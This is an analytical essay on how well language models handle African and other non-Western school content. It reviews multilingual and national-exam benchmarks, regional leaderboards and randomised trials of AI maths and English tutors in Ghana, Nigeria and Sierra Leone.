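A model may answer a question wrongly in Yoruba because it processes Yoruba poorly, or because it would get the question wrong in any language. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) is designed to distinguish these causes. Native speakers at Obafemi Awolowo University in Nigeria wrote 100 questions about official statistics, mostly on population and health, such as Nigeria's fertility rate in a given year. Each question has versions about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, with answers drawn from that country's statistics. Each version is available in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, so every model is tested on 1,500 questions (100 × 3 × 5).

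A fall in the score from English to Yoruba for the same country is a language effect. A fall from Britain to Nigeria in the same language is a knowledge effect. These are the averages for eight models:

| Language of the question | About the US | About the UK | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.2% | 49.2% | 20.1% |
| Yoruba | 26.6% | 27.5% | 11.2% |

In English, models scored 30 points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the other two countries. Asking about Nigeria in Yoruba instead of English lowered scores by only nine more points. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is the main problem.

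Comparing the 30-point drop between countries with the nine-point drop between languages understates the effect of language, because models scored only 20 points on the Nigerian questions in English. On the British and American questions, switching to Yoruba lowered scores by 22 to 24 points. The switch to Yoruba removed 44% to 47% of correct answers for all three countries, while switching from British or American questions to Nigerian ones removed about 60% in English. Knowledge therefore still had a larger effect than language, but not three times as large.

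A question's country affected scores more than its language did, especially for the best models. In English, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 scored 66% to 79% on the British and American questions, but only 28% or 29% on the Nigerian ones. In Yoruba, they scored 19% to 24% on the Nigerian questions, a much smaller drop from English than the weaker models had. Two small models adapted for African languages scored lower than these three in every language.

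Afolabi and colleagues also let the models answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language, which changed the average score by less than two points in every case. This rules out trouble with writing Yoruba, but the models still had to understand the questions. The paper's inference that a model which fails on a Yoruba question does not know the fact therefore goes too far. On average, the models answered 20% of the Nigerian questions correctly in English and 11% in Yoruba, so they must have known some facts that they could not retrieve from a Yoruba question.

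The Nigerian questions are also less varied than a set of 100 might seem, since 81 of the answers come from one survey report. A developer might close much of the gap just by adding that report to the training data.

NaijaFacts tests knowledge of Nigeria, not science. Fertility rates differ between Nigeria and Britain, but acceleration is calculated the same way in both, so the knowledge effect should matter in school science only where the content is local, as with soils, crops or the names that examiners accept. The British and American columns may be the better guide to physics, since models knew more of those answers and language lowered their scores by 22 to 24 points.

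Even for facts about Africa, results depend on the subject. Afolabi and colleagues gave their best model English questions about all 54 African countries, and it scored 26% on statistics, 96% on culture and 98% on politics. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) tests models on pictures of everyday culture in 15 African languages and English, and they struggled more with language than with cultural knowledge. Afolabi and colleagues attribute the difference to how much people write about culture online, which means models mostly know the facts and struggle only with the language. That knowledge has gaps, however, and MBZUAI's *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa* points out that models also made mistakes on the cultural questions in English. Like culture, school science is widely covered, because textbooks and websites everywhere explain the same laws.

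### A small gap in PluraMath

*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller language gap in maths. Native speakers corrected translations of 500 problems into 18 less-resourced languages, and the study tested 27 models on them. On average, models scored 2.15 points lower in these languages than in four well-resourced ones. Greek and Polish had the smallest gap, at 0.67 points. Amharic, the only African language among the 18, and Chuvash, spoken in Russia, had the largest, at 4.86 points.

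GPT-4o's 26-point gap between English and Amharic in AfriMGSM is on a different scale from the PluraMath scores. PluraMath has four levels of problems, from school maths to olympiads, weighted 1, 2, 4 and 8, so the easiest level counts for one-fifteenth of the score. A model that solved every problem at that level and no others would score 6.7%, and failing a quarter of them in Amharic would lower its score by only 1.7 points. A serious weakness in school maths could therefore go unnoticed in the average. PluraMath scores were also low in every language, which leaves less room for a gap. GPT-5.4 averaged 16.2% in the well-resourced languages and 15.7% in the others.

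Hämmerl and colleagues associate the better results mainly with a general ability to follow instructions, and less with skill in the language. However, models had to put the final answer in a marked box or it counted as wrong, so the scoring itself guarantees some link between following instructions and scoring well. Translation skill was also moderately correlated with accuracy in maths (0.45), which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that it matters little.

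The models also had a limit of 2,000 tokens per answer, and people who read a sample of the answers found that many stopped before the end. The tokenizer that Hämmerl and colleagues used to measure the problems split Amharic text into notably more tokens than English, so a model that reasons in Amharic reaches the limit sooner. A rerun with a higher limit, with results reported for each level, would show how much of the 4.86 points is due to the limit.

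### How much of the shortfall is language

Three models have been tested on GSM8K problems both in African languages and in the English versions that Karim and colleagues rewrote with names and foods from Somalia, Pakistan and four other countries. The scoring rules differed, but the gap between the results is too large for that to explain.

| Model | Average loss with local names and settings, in English | Average loss in 16 African languages |
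|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3 points | 31.4 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.5 points | 57.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.2 points | 62.2 points |

Nearly all of the African shortfall that researchers have measured in school maths therefore appears when models are tested in African languages, and bad translation and faulty scoring may account for some of it. The shortfall was large in 2024. By late 2026 it is probably small for the strongest models in Swahili and Yoruba, larger for small models, and unknown for most other languages. The evidence for science is thinner, resting mainly on translated ARC questions, but it supports the same conclusion.

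None of this applies to a pupil in Kumasi who studies chemistry in English. If a model has difficulty with her syllabus, the cause is the content, and tests like AfriMGSM cannot detect that because they have no African content. To measure the effects of both language and content in science, researchers could borrow the design of NaijaFacts. They would take a WASSCE exam paper and an American one of equal difficulty, prepare each in English and Yoruba, and compare the four scores. Translators would first have to agree on Yoruba words for many of the chemistry terms.

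## National exams from other regions, and why leaderboards rarely include them

A benchmark made from WASSCE science papers would have many precedents. Since 2023, researchers have built benchmarks from the school, university entrance and licensing exams of dozens of countries, many outside the West. Few of these benchmarks appear in the rankings most people consult, though it isn't obvious how much that matters.

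### Exams from India and China

India's elite engineering colleges, the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), choose their students with an exam called JEE Advanced. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (Arora, Singh and Mausam, 2023) introduced JEEBench, a set of 515 physics, chemistry and maths problems from the exam's 2016 to 2023 papers. GPT-4, the best model tested, scored 30.9% overall with a plain prompt (42% in chemistry, 35% in physics and 21% in maths). Its overall score rose to 38.9% when it reasoned through each problem eight times and the researchers took its most common answer.

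GPT-4 solved more than 80% of a small sample of high-school science and maths questions from MMLU, and about 60% of a sample from MATH. JEE Advanced is harder: only about 5% of candidates get through it, and its maths papers include calculus and differential equations, which MATH does not. GPT-4 might well have scored the same on an equally difficult American exam, so its lower scores on JEE Advanced don't show that it had trouble with Indian material.

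JEE Advanced deducts marks for wrong answers, as Ghana's quiz does. When Arora and colleagues explained the marking scheme in the prompt, GPT-4's score fell. It scored much higher when a program withheld any answer that had not come up often enough in repeated attempts, enough to place it among the top 10% to 20% of human candidates in 2023. Telling a model how the NSMQ riddles award points might therefore not be enough to make it wait for more clues, although newer models may handle such instructions better than GPT-4 did.

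*MILU* (Verma, Khan and colleagues, 2024) covers far more subjects. Its 79,617 multiple-choice questions, in English and ten Indian languages, come mostly from national and state exams. GPT-4o had the highest average, at 74.7%. The open models did better in science and engineering than in the arts, law and social science, where more of the content is Indian. Some science questions also require local knowledge. To answer one about which kind of waves FASTag uses at toll gates (radio waves), a pupil needs to know that FASTag is India's electronic toll tag, as well as the physics.

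A quarter of MILU's questions are translations. Where a subject had fewer than 100 questions in a language, MILU added questions that GPT-4o translated from the English set. Translations make up under 1% of the Hindi questions but 83% of the Punjabi ones, though the translated questions still come from an Indian curriculum.

China has several tests of this kind. C-Eval has 13,948 multiple-choice questions at four levels, from middle school to professional exams. GPT-4 scored 68.7% on it in 2023, with 67.1% in science and maths, 77.6% in social science and 64.5% in the humanities. GAOKAO-Bench has 2,811 questions from the university entrance exams of 2010 to 2022, some of which need written answers. GPT-4 did much better on its English questions than on its maths questions. *GAOKAO-MM* (Zong and Qiu, 2024) is a similar test for models that can read images.

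### Exams from other countries

*M3Exam* (Zhang, Aljunied and colleagues, 2023) contains 12,317 official exam questions in nine languages from three stages of schooling. The languages include Swahili and Afrikaans, which makes it one of the few such collections with any African exam questions. GPT-4 struggled most with languages that have little text online and with non-Latin scripts. *Large Language Models Only Pass Primary School Exams in Indonesia* (Koto, Aisyah and colleagues) introduces IndoMMLU, a set of 14,981 questions, from primary school to university entrance, collected by teachers employed for the project. None of the models tested passed the exams above primary level.

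The largest collection is *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), which has 197,243 questions in 44 languages from exams in 52 countries. The Estonian and Lithuanian questions in Thellmann and colleagues' study came from it. About 60% of the questions in *INCLUDE* were new, and the rest came from existing tests such as ArabicMMLU, which has 14,575 questions from school exams in North Africa, the Levant and the Gulf.

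GPT-4o scored about 77% on a balanced sample of INCLUDE. Maths and chemistry were among its weakest subjects, although their answers do not depend on where the exam was set. History is a better test of whether local content lowers scores, because many countries set exams on both their own history and world history. GPT-4o did better on world history in every language with both kinds of exam except Telugu. So local content probably lowered its history scores, while its maths scores were low for some other reason, most likely that the questions were hard.

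A short limit on response length could also make a model look much worse at a country's exams than it was. When Romanou and colleagues raised GPT-4o's limit from 50 tokens to 512, its average score rose by 3.1 points, but its score in Uzbek rose by 17.2. In the languages with the largest gains, GPT-4o had often been explaining the question before answering, and the shorter limit cut it off.

*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models for Spanish Language* (Miranda, Pichardo-Lagunas and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard on 374 questions from three sample admission exams for Mexico's National Polytechnic Institute. GPT-3.5 scored 60.94% and Bard 60.42%. Across the three exams, GPT-3.5 answered 72% of the physics questions correctly, 59% of the chemistry and 56% of the maths. It also scored 56% in Spanish reading and writing, so science was not a particular weakness.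 On the engineering exam, both chatbots scored high enough for admission to at least half of the institute's engineering and physical science programmes. The researchers helped by rewording questions that the chatbots could not follow.

| Test | Source exams | Science and maths compared with other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| JEEBench | Indian engineering entrance | No other subjects; maths lowest |
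| MILU | Indian national and state exams | Higher than arts, law and social science |
| C-Eval | Chinese school, university and professional exams | Close to the overall average |
| GAOKAO-Bench | Chinese university entrance | Maths well below English |
| INCLUDE | Exams from 52 countries | Maths and chemistry among the lowest |
| Mexican admission exams | National Polytechnic Institute | Physics above average for GPT-3.5, maths below |

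These results are from 2023 and 2024 models, and current models would score much higher. The differences between subjects are more informative. Science scores were high where the questions mostly tested facts and low where they needed long calculations, as in JEE Advanced, so they don't suggest that science from outside the West is especially hard for models.

Most of the collections also leave out questions with diagrams, which are common in physics. Arora and colleagues removed about 40% of the JEE problems because they included diagrams. *Kaleidoscope* (2025) fills part of the gap with exam questions in many languages, and 55% of the questions require the model to understand an image. *EuraGovExam* (2026) keeps the original layout of civil service exams from India, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the European Union. It covers 17 subject areas, so researchers can compare the effects of subject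 and place.

### Why sub-Saharan Africa has so few

MILU has about 30 times as many questions as NSMQ Riddles and Olufemi and colleagues' set of Nigerian exam papers combined. INCLUDE does little to narrow this gap, because none of its 44 languages is native to sub-Saharan Africa and it excludes English, the language of the WASSCE.

The clearest difference is access to past papers. JEE Advanced has an official online archive. Verma and colleagues collected MILU's questions from exam websites where staff had usually labelled the topic and subject experts had checked the answers. For the two West African sets, researchers had no such source and had to track down copies themselves.

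Copyright makes it harder to include national exams in benchmarks. Romanou and colleagues used only exams with no licensing problems, which rules out any exam whose owner forbids copying. An exam board that earns money from selling past papers has little reason to give them away, and a researcher who scans them anyway may be unable to publish the result.

Funding also matters. The EkStep Foundation and Nilekani Philanthropies, two Indian charitable funders, supported the work on MILU. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) argue in *Open Veins of AI Auditing* that the Global South lags in AI evaluation because it lacks funding rather than capacity, since skilled evaluators appear once somebody pays for their work. They want the development agencies and charities that fund AI projects to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants.

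Their argument is about checking AI systems already in use, which costs far more than compiling exam questions. Three people built JEEBench, so a WASSCE version need not be expensive. But all three had worked at IIT Delhi, which selects its students with JEE Advanced. They knew the exam, could get the papers from a website and had the training to test language models. West Africa has fewer researchers with all these advantages, which is probably as much of an obstacle as money.

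### Olympiad problems from Eastern Europe

*EEFSUVA* (Khatibi, Radamovich and Brenner, 2025) tests whether models do worse on competition maths problems from places poorly represented in their training data. Most of its 39 problems come from regional and national olympiads in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union, and a few come from the Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold. Eastern Europe is not part of the Global South and has a very strong tradition in competition maths, so the study can provide evidence about little-known sources, but not about poor countries or weak school systems.

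GPT-5 Thinking solved 14 of the 39 problems (35.9%). Khatibi and colleagues compare this with the 38.1% GPT-5 scored on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, as measured by MathArena, a website that ranks models on maths contests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6% on the Olympiad and zero on the new problems.

GPT-5 shows no clear drop, because the two-point difference is far smaller than the 95% margin of error, which is about 15 percentage points with 39 problems. The scores also measure different things. Olympiad contestants have to write proofs, which can earn partial credit, whereas EEFSUVA checks only the final answer and gives a model a second attempt if the first is wrong.

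Gemini's score of zero is too low to be bad luck, since a model with a 31.6% chance of solving each problem would fail all 39 less than once in a million times. The score is also strange for a model that scored 90% on a contest at Brown University. If Khatibi and colleagues kept problems partly because Gemini had failed them, a zero would be inevitable, and they do not describe any step that would have prevented such selection.

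Their arguments about contamination also conflict. They chose these olympiads because the problems had circulated so little that models were unlikely to have seen them. Later they argue that problems at least five years old were almost certainly in the training data, so the low scores must reflect real difficulty. Some of the sources were not obscure, including English-language collections of olympiad problems from around the world and solutions to the Putnam, an American university contest.

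*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of graded proofs by language models, allows a fairer comparison. Models got 34.2% of 203 solutions right on the Zhautykov Olympiad in Kazakhstan, one of the contests that Khatibi and colleagues drew on, and 35.1% of 190 right on the USA Mathematical Olympiad. They scored only 18.0% on problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known source. A second set of solutions to American problems in the same corpus scored 66.7%, so the choice of problems or models can matter far more than the country. On this evidence, an unfamiliar origin makes little difference at competition level.

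### The case for regional leaderboards

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores on chosen benchmarks. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Banerjee and Saha (2026) argue that leaderboards serve the Global South badly because of how people run them, not because data is lacking. They say good regional benchmarks already exist, and name MILU and two others for India, IrokoBench for Africa and AlGhafa for Arabic. Global leaderboards leave these out, and no rule requires their operators to add them.

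The argument centres on commercial pressure, which paying customers in rich countries can apply when a leaderboard misleads them. Speakers of Hindi, Swahili or Arabic have less leverage, so researchers can document a failure that affects them without anyone having to fix it. Banerjee and Saha propose regional leaderboards with independent governance from the start, including rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for changing the metrics. The 58 AI practitioners they consulted in India consistently preferred formal governance and wanted operators to disclose such conflicts.

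The consultation shows what kind of ranking these practitioners would trust, but not whether developers would take notice of one. A regional body would also have no more power than anyone else to make a global leaderboard adopt its tests.

The claim that the data exist is much stronger for India than for Africa, where most tests of school science have yet to be built. Adding IrokoBench's translated American questions to a leaderboard would help measure models' Yoruba, but not their knowledge of the Nigerian syllabus.

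Some regional leaderboards have appeared. Khan's *Indic LLM-Arena* (2025) announces one for India from the research group AI4Bharat, arguing that global rankings remain overwhelmingly English-centric. Inception's *Driving equitable AI access for underrepresented languages with the 3C3H Leaderboards Initiative* (2025) describes a ranking for Moroccan Arabic and planned benchmarks for Hindi, African languages and others. But AI4Bharat and Inception, a company in Abu Dhabi, also develop language models. Either could end up ranking its own model against a rival's, which Banerjee and Saha want independent governance to prevent.

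### What appeared in 2026

Developers also publish scores themselves, in documents called system cards, and Anthropic's have included one Indian test, MILU. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, lists results for MILU and Global MMLU, as did a system card from February.

No leaderboard rule required this, so a developer can adopt a regional test voluntarily. The choice of test still fits the argument about commercial pressure, since India is a huge market for AI products. The September card has no test from an African school system. It also lists MILU under multilingual performance, separately from its maths and science results, so a reader interested in science would probably miss it.

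MathArena is closer to what Banerjee and Saha have in mind. Khatibi and colleagues compared their results with those from five of its contests in September 2025. Four were American, and the fifth was the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Would more regional tests add anything?

One reason to leave regional exams out of leaderboards is that they mostly rank models in the same order as other exams do. Translated MMLU ranked models in much the same order as Swedish and Estonian exams did. In MILU, GPT-4o came first and Gemini 1.5 Pro second in all 11 languages, so a buyer comparing the two would have made the same choice from the English results as from the Tamil ones.

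On MILU, GPT-4o scored 81.8% in English and 70.1% in Odia, a language of eastern India, while Google's much smaller Gemma 2 9B dropped from 69.8% to 40.4%. The two sets of questions differ, although about two-thirds of the Odia questions are translations from the English set. A school that wanted a small model to run offline might choose Gemma based on its English score, then find it much less accurate in Odia.

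Rankings based on people's votes may vary more than rankings based on exams. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Chughtai and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 89,000 comparisons between 52 models in 116 languages and argues that one worldwide ranking hides real differences among users. Votes also reflect style and tone, so they are weaker evidence of how well a model does chemistry than of how well it converses.

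Noise is a good reason to ignore some regional tests. A 39-problem set like EEFSUVA can't separate two models of similar strength. INCLUDE is large overall, but its balanced sample has at most 50 science and maths questions per language, so a score of 77% on those questions in any one language has a margin of error of about 12 points. MILU is large enough that the margin of error on its overall score is well under one point.

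Leaderboards and developers do not apply this standard consistently. Anthropic's February system card included the American AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, so a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 14 points. JEEBench, which draws on an Indian exam, has 515 problems and a margin of about four points, so it would be the better choice if noise were the main concern.

Contamination is a more serious problem. JEE Advanced papers are in a public archive, and MILU's questions and answers were on exam websites before the benchmark existed, so a high score on either could reflect memorized answers. Romanou and colleagues planned to release INCLUDE in batches over four months to slow contamination, but many of the original exams were already online.

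Researchers could avoid contamination by testing models on each year's new exam papers, as they do with the AIME. JEE Advanced has two papers a year with 50 to 60 questions each, so even without the questions that need diagrams, it would supply more new problems than the AIME does. A leaderboard could use the WASSCE in the same way if the West African Examinations Council agreed to share the papers and marking schemes after the exam.

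### Evaluation without exam papers

Some researchers think that exam scores, local or not, don't measure what matters most in poorer countries. Pant, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI for low-resource contexts*, argue that the usual tests leave out the practical limits under which people use AI there. Rawat, He and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Billion AI Index*, propose judging systems on ten dimensions that include whether people can afford them and run them on local infrastructure. They tried out the index in interviews with eleven founders, developers and other practitioners, who found it useful but asked for evidence from particular fields. Neither approach replaces a chemistry test, because an affordable and reliable tutor still has to get the chemistry right.

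Samiksha, the largest community-built evaluation in India, is based on questions people might ask a chatbot. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) built it with Microsoft Research and Karya, an Indian company that employs data workers. According to CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, it has more than 25,000 queries in 11 languages across six domains, and over 100,000 human judgements of the answers.

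The team interviewed civil society organisations in fields such as health, education and agriculture about what people need to know. Karya's workers then wrote queries in their own languages. Other workers compared answers from several models for clarity, relevance, accuracy and conciseness, and experts checked a sample of the comparisons.

In one query, a woman writes in a mix of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safe but does not want him to go to jail. A chatbot replies in English with a section of the domestic violence law. That answer would probably count as correct on an exam, but it does not deal with her problem. An answer based on local experience gives her the number of a confidential women's helpline that is open all day, in the same mix of languages she used.

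A school science benchmark like Samiksha could collect the questions pupils ask their teachers, including confused ones that never appear in exams. It would have no fixed answer key to leak, but it would cost more than an exam benchmark because people would have to judge the answers again for every new model. Two groups of judges might also disagree, which would make scores harder to compare between countries. CIP reports interest from Brazil, Uganda and Sri Lanka, and Sri Lanka has already run a small version.

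## What the gap means for African classrooms

A gap in the benchmarks harms a pupil in Kumasi only if it affects the tools she uses. People who call the gap unfair rely on four claims:

1. Schools and ministries choose AI systems partly by their benchmark scores.
2. Scores on Western tests do not show how well a system handles an African curriculum.
3. When a system handles that curriculum badly, African pupils suffer for its mistakes.
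4. Developers improve what benchmarks measure, so their systems get better at American schoolwork faster than at African schoolwork.

Developers might neglect the West African syllabus because nobody measures performance on it, even if schools ignored benchmark scores altogether. A misleading score could also persuade a school to buy the wrong tool, even if developers treated every syllabus alike. Both harms depend on Western scores failing to predict performance in African classrooms, and the evidence for that is mixed. Scores on translated MMLU predicted fairly well how models would rank on Swedish and Estonian exams, and using local names and foods in GSM8K questions lowered most models' scores by only about two points. A model that is good at American maths is therefore probably good at Ghanaian maths in English. There is less reason to expect American maths scores to predict how well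 a small model works in Twi, or how well a model does a task such as marking.

*Cultural bias in West Africa's school‑leaver exam questions* (Baidoo-Anu and Raji) points out that the WASSCE affects more than university admission, since Ghana's police, immigration service and armed forces also require passes in core subjects such as English and maths. An AI tutor that taught a pupil the wrong method could therefore do lasting harm, but the exam's importance doesn't show how often tutors do this.

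It is hard to test whether developers improve what benchmarks measure. Scores on the tests that companies advertise have risen quickly, but so have scores in Yoruba and Swahili, and general progress could explain much of both increases. Researchers could check whether models improve faster on a syllabus after a popular benchmark for it appears.

Benchmark scores seem to have played little part in the choice of tool for three trials of AI tutoring in West Africa. A school network tested its own product in Ghana, and Google tested its own in Sierra Leone. In Nigeria, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) used Microsoft Copilot, which was free and required only registration. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, their paper on the trial, mentions in a footnote that GPT-4, the model behind Copilot, scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, but that is little evidence of how well it teaches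 English to 15-year-olds.

### Rori in Ghana

Rising Academies, a network that runs schools in Ghana, makes Rori, a maths tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp. *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) tested Rori in 11 of these schools, randomly assigning five to use it and six to carry on as usual. Pupils in the five schools used it for two half-hour sessions a week during their study period.

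Rori is more structured than a general chatbot. Pupils work through a course of more than 500 short lessons, each with an explanation and practice questions. A pupil who gets stuck receives a hint and then a worked solution. Rori uses language models to interpret what pupils type and to hold some open-ended conversation with them about their goals. Since the lessons seem to supply most of the maths, a GSM8K score for the underlying model would be a poor measure of how well Rori teaches.

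Henkel and colleagues gave pupils the same 35-question test in February and August 2023. Pupils in the Rori schools improved by 5.13 questions on average, and the others by 2.12. The difference of 3.01 questions was 0.36 of the standard deviation of pupils' scores, a large effect for an educational programme. The researchers estimated the running cost at about $5 per pupil.

The result has two weaknesses. The Rori pupils had an extra hour of maths each week, so some of the gain may have come from practice that a printed workbook could also have provided. The Rori schools lost 100 of their 336 pupils before the second test, compared with 60 of 301 in the other schools. If pupils with poor attendance would have improved least, this larger loss made Rori look more effective than it was.

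Henkel and colleagues also analysed the 477 remaining pupils as if they were independent, although they had randomised whole schools. Pupils at the same school share teachers, so their gains are likely to be similar. The usual correction multiplies the variance of the result by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of pupils per school, here about 43, and *ρ* is the correlation between the gains of pupils at the same school. The standard error without the correction is about 0.6 questions. If *ρ* were 0.1, it would rise to about 1.4, and with only 11 schools a difference of three questions would fall just short of statistical significance. Rori may well have worked, but the trial is weaker evidence than the reported p-value of under 0.001 suggests.

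The lessons and the test both follow the Global Proficiency Framework, an international set of standards, rather than Ghana's syllabus. The test covered numeracy and algebra from grades 3 to 5. The trial therefore shows that an internationally designed course can help Ghanaian pupils with basic maths, but not whether Rori helps them pass Ghanaian exams.

Further trials should show whether the result holds elsewhere. J-PAL's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings* describes a pilot planned for 24 schools, including government schools and other low-cost private schools, using questions from the international TIMSS study. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* proposes a larger trial in 45 schools with about 8,100 pupils. The trial would randomise classrooms, which is more precise than randomising a few schools.

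### General chatbots in Nigeria and Sierra Leone

The Nigerian and Sierra Leonean trials used general chatbots, and their tests followed the national curriculum.

| Country | Tool | Subject | Schools | Extra lesson time | Effect size | Basis of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Rori | Maths | 11 | One hour a week | 0.36 | International framework |
| Nigeria | Microsoft Copilot | English | 9 | Twelve 90-minute sessions | 0.23 | Nigerian curriculum |
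| Sierra Leone | Google Gemini | Maths | 12 | None | 0.26 | Sierra Leonean curriculum |

De Simone and colleagues ran their programme after school in Benin City for six weeks in June and July 2024. About half of the eligible pupils volunteered, and the researchers chose among the volunteers at random. Pupils worked in pairs on topics from the first-year English syllabus. Each session began with a prompt written by the project team that used names and customs familiar in southern Nigeria. Teachers walked round the room to keep the conversations on task.

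The paper's headline effect is 0.31 standard deviations, but that test included questions on AI and digital skills, which the programme taught directly. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which compares trials of this kind, omits the combined figure for that reason. The effect on English alone was 0.23. Pupils selected for the programme also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on their ordinary end-of-year English exam, even though it covered far more than the six weeks' topics. This is direct evidence that a general American chatbot, with prompts fitted to the syllabus, can raise marks on a Nigerian school exam, but only indirect evidence about maths and science, because the subject was English.

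The Sierra Leonean trial is the best evidence for maths. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on the trial, which the company ran with its partner Fab AI among 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms in Port Loko District. Within each school and year group, they randomly chose half the classrooms to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which asks pupils questions instead of simply giving answers. These classes used it in two of their four weekly maths lessons from October to December 2025. Because Gemini replaced ordinary teaching instead of adding to it, extra lesson time cannot explain the gain.

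An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and marked the tests. Pupils in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations higher, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Google equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of schooling. This implies that a typical year of schooling in poorer countries adds only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, which is why the figure is so large for nine weeks.

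Results also differed widely between year groups. Grade 8 gained about 0.35 standard deviations, while the estimate for grade 7 was −0.08. Only 16 of the classrooms were in grade 7, so the negative figure may be due to chance, but there is no sign that Gemini helped the younger pupils. Pupils who started with higher scores also gained more. The gain was only about 0.06 standard deviations for a pupil who started one standard deviation below the average, about 0.25 for one who started at the average, and about 0.45 for one who started one standard deviation above it. De Simone and colleagues also found larger gains among pupils who had done better before the programme.

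A benchmark based on the Sierra Leonean syllabus would not have predicted this, because it would measure how accurately Gemini answers questions, not which pupils learn from using it. Google expects that helping weaker pupils will take deliberate work on teaching methods and classroom activities, and that more accurate models will not automatically help them.

### What a local benchmark would add

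All three trials took place before NSMQ Riddles, the benchmark from the Ghanaian quiz, appeared in May 2026. So a tool can help African pupils without a local benchmark, at least in basic maths and English. Leading models were already strong in those subjects, and the trials did not cover WASSCE chemistry or physics.

People also did much of the work of adapting Gemini to local classrooms, which a benchmark might otherwise have shown to be necessary. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the objectives for each lesson, wrote the opening prompts and learned to tell Gemini the pupils' grade and country. They also had a chance to correct mistakes, whereas a pupil revising alone has no teacher to do any of this.

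How people set up a model can matter more than the model itself. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* summarises a trial with 839 Turkish high-school pupils who practised maths with GPT-4. Those who used the plain version solved more practice problems than the control group, but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a later exam without AI. Pupils whose version had instructions to act as a tutor scored only 0.01 lower. Both versions used GPT-4, so a benchmark score for the model would not have distinguished them.

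Still, a trial is a slow and imprecise way to find errors. Google updated Gemini during the Sierra Leonean trial, so pupils used one model for about six weeks and another for the last three, and the result does not show which taught better. A school could rerun a benchmark within hours of an update, but repeating the trial would take another term.

A learning gain also does not show how many wrong answers pupils received. Google sorted the 113,344 messages by topic and teaching style, and found that 97.4% belonged to on-topic conversations. This suggests that pupils were paying attention, but an on-topic explanation can still be wrong or use an unfamiliar method. Google had planned to report results by area of maths, such as algebra and geometry, but the test had too few questions on each. A benchmark with several hundred syllabus questions could include enough on each area.

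One teacher in Sierra Leone was pleased to learn from Gemini that the zero in a number such as 305 is called a "placeholder". But a general maths test would not show whether Gemini's terms match those local examiners expect.

A local test would probably add most if it covered marking. The core WASSCE maths exam has 50 multiple-choice questions worth one mark each, according to *Do High-Stakes Exams Promote Consistent Educational Standards?* (Rossiter, Abreh and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Center for Global Development. Candidates also answer five written questions worth 8 marks each and five worth 12. Written work therefore carries 100 of the 150 marks, and markers can give partial credit for it. Checking short answers, as Rori does, is very different from this kind of marking, and a model that can solve the written questions may still mark answers to them badly.

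### Careers advice and curriculum tools

Poor fit is easier to see in advice that depends on the country. In *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance*, Eze, Lunn and Berhane (2025) asked six models about entry-level computing jobs in ten African countries. They gave each answer one point for each of four things it mentioned: the local technology industry, local languages or culture, a national policy, and a local institution. The 60 answers earned 85 of a possible 240 points, or 35.4%. Meta's Llama 3 did best, with 67.5%, while a small model from Mistral earned no points for any country.

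Eze and colleagues say in their discussion that 32 of 60 answers had no local content, but in their results section they say 15. Only 15 fits their tables. If 32 answers had scored zero, the other 28 would have needed to average just over three points each, and the scores for individual countries are too low for that. So about a quarter of the answers had no local content, and ten of those 15 came from Mistral's model.

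The scores count mentions and don't measure the quality of the advice. Llama earned a point for telling students in April 2025 to follow Tunisia's "Digital Tunisia 2020" strategy, whose target year had long passed. The wording of the question may also have affected the answers, because the models were asked which "LLM skills or competencies" students needed, but Eze and colleagues treated the replies as general careers advice. Some omissions would still matter to a student. For example, two models told Nigerians to build contacts through LinkedIn but didn't mention the personal referrals through which many people in African countries find work.

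This is weak evidence about maths and science, where less depends on the country. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

Developers can supply some of the missing knowledge without training a new model. *GenAITEd Ghana* (Nyaaba, Kyeremeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype for the colleges that train Ghana's teachers. When a student teacher asks a question, the system searches approved course material and passes the relevant parts to a language model, which uses them in its answer. Further instructions keep the model within the curriculum, and lecturers can create their own assistants for each course.

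Experts who reviewed the prototype considered it suitable for Ghanaian teacher education, though they worried that students would rely on it too much. Nyaaba and colleagues did not measure whether anyone learned more from using it. Access to the right syllabus also does not guarantee a right answer, because the search may find the wrong passage or the model may misinterpret it.

Kwame for Science, a question-answering service from the start-up Kwame AI, has faced a tougher test. Nyaaba and colleagues cite results from eight months in which 750 people in 32 countries asked it roughly 1,500 questions. Its top-three accuracy was 87.2%, so for about one question in eight, none of its three best answers was good enough. Because the questions came from users, the figure is more relevant to a school than a score on American exam questions.

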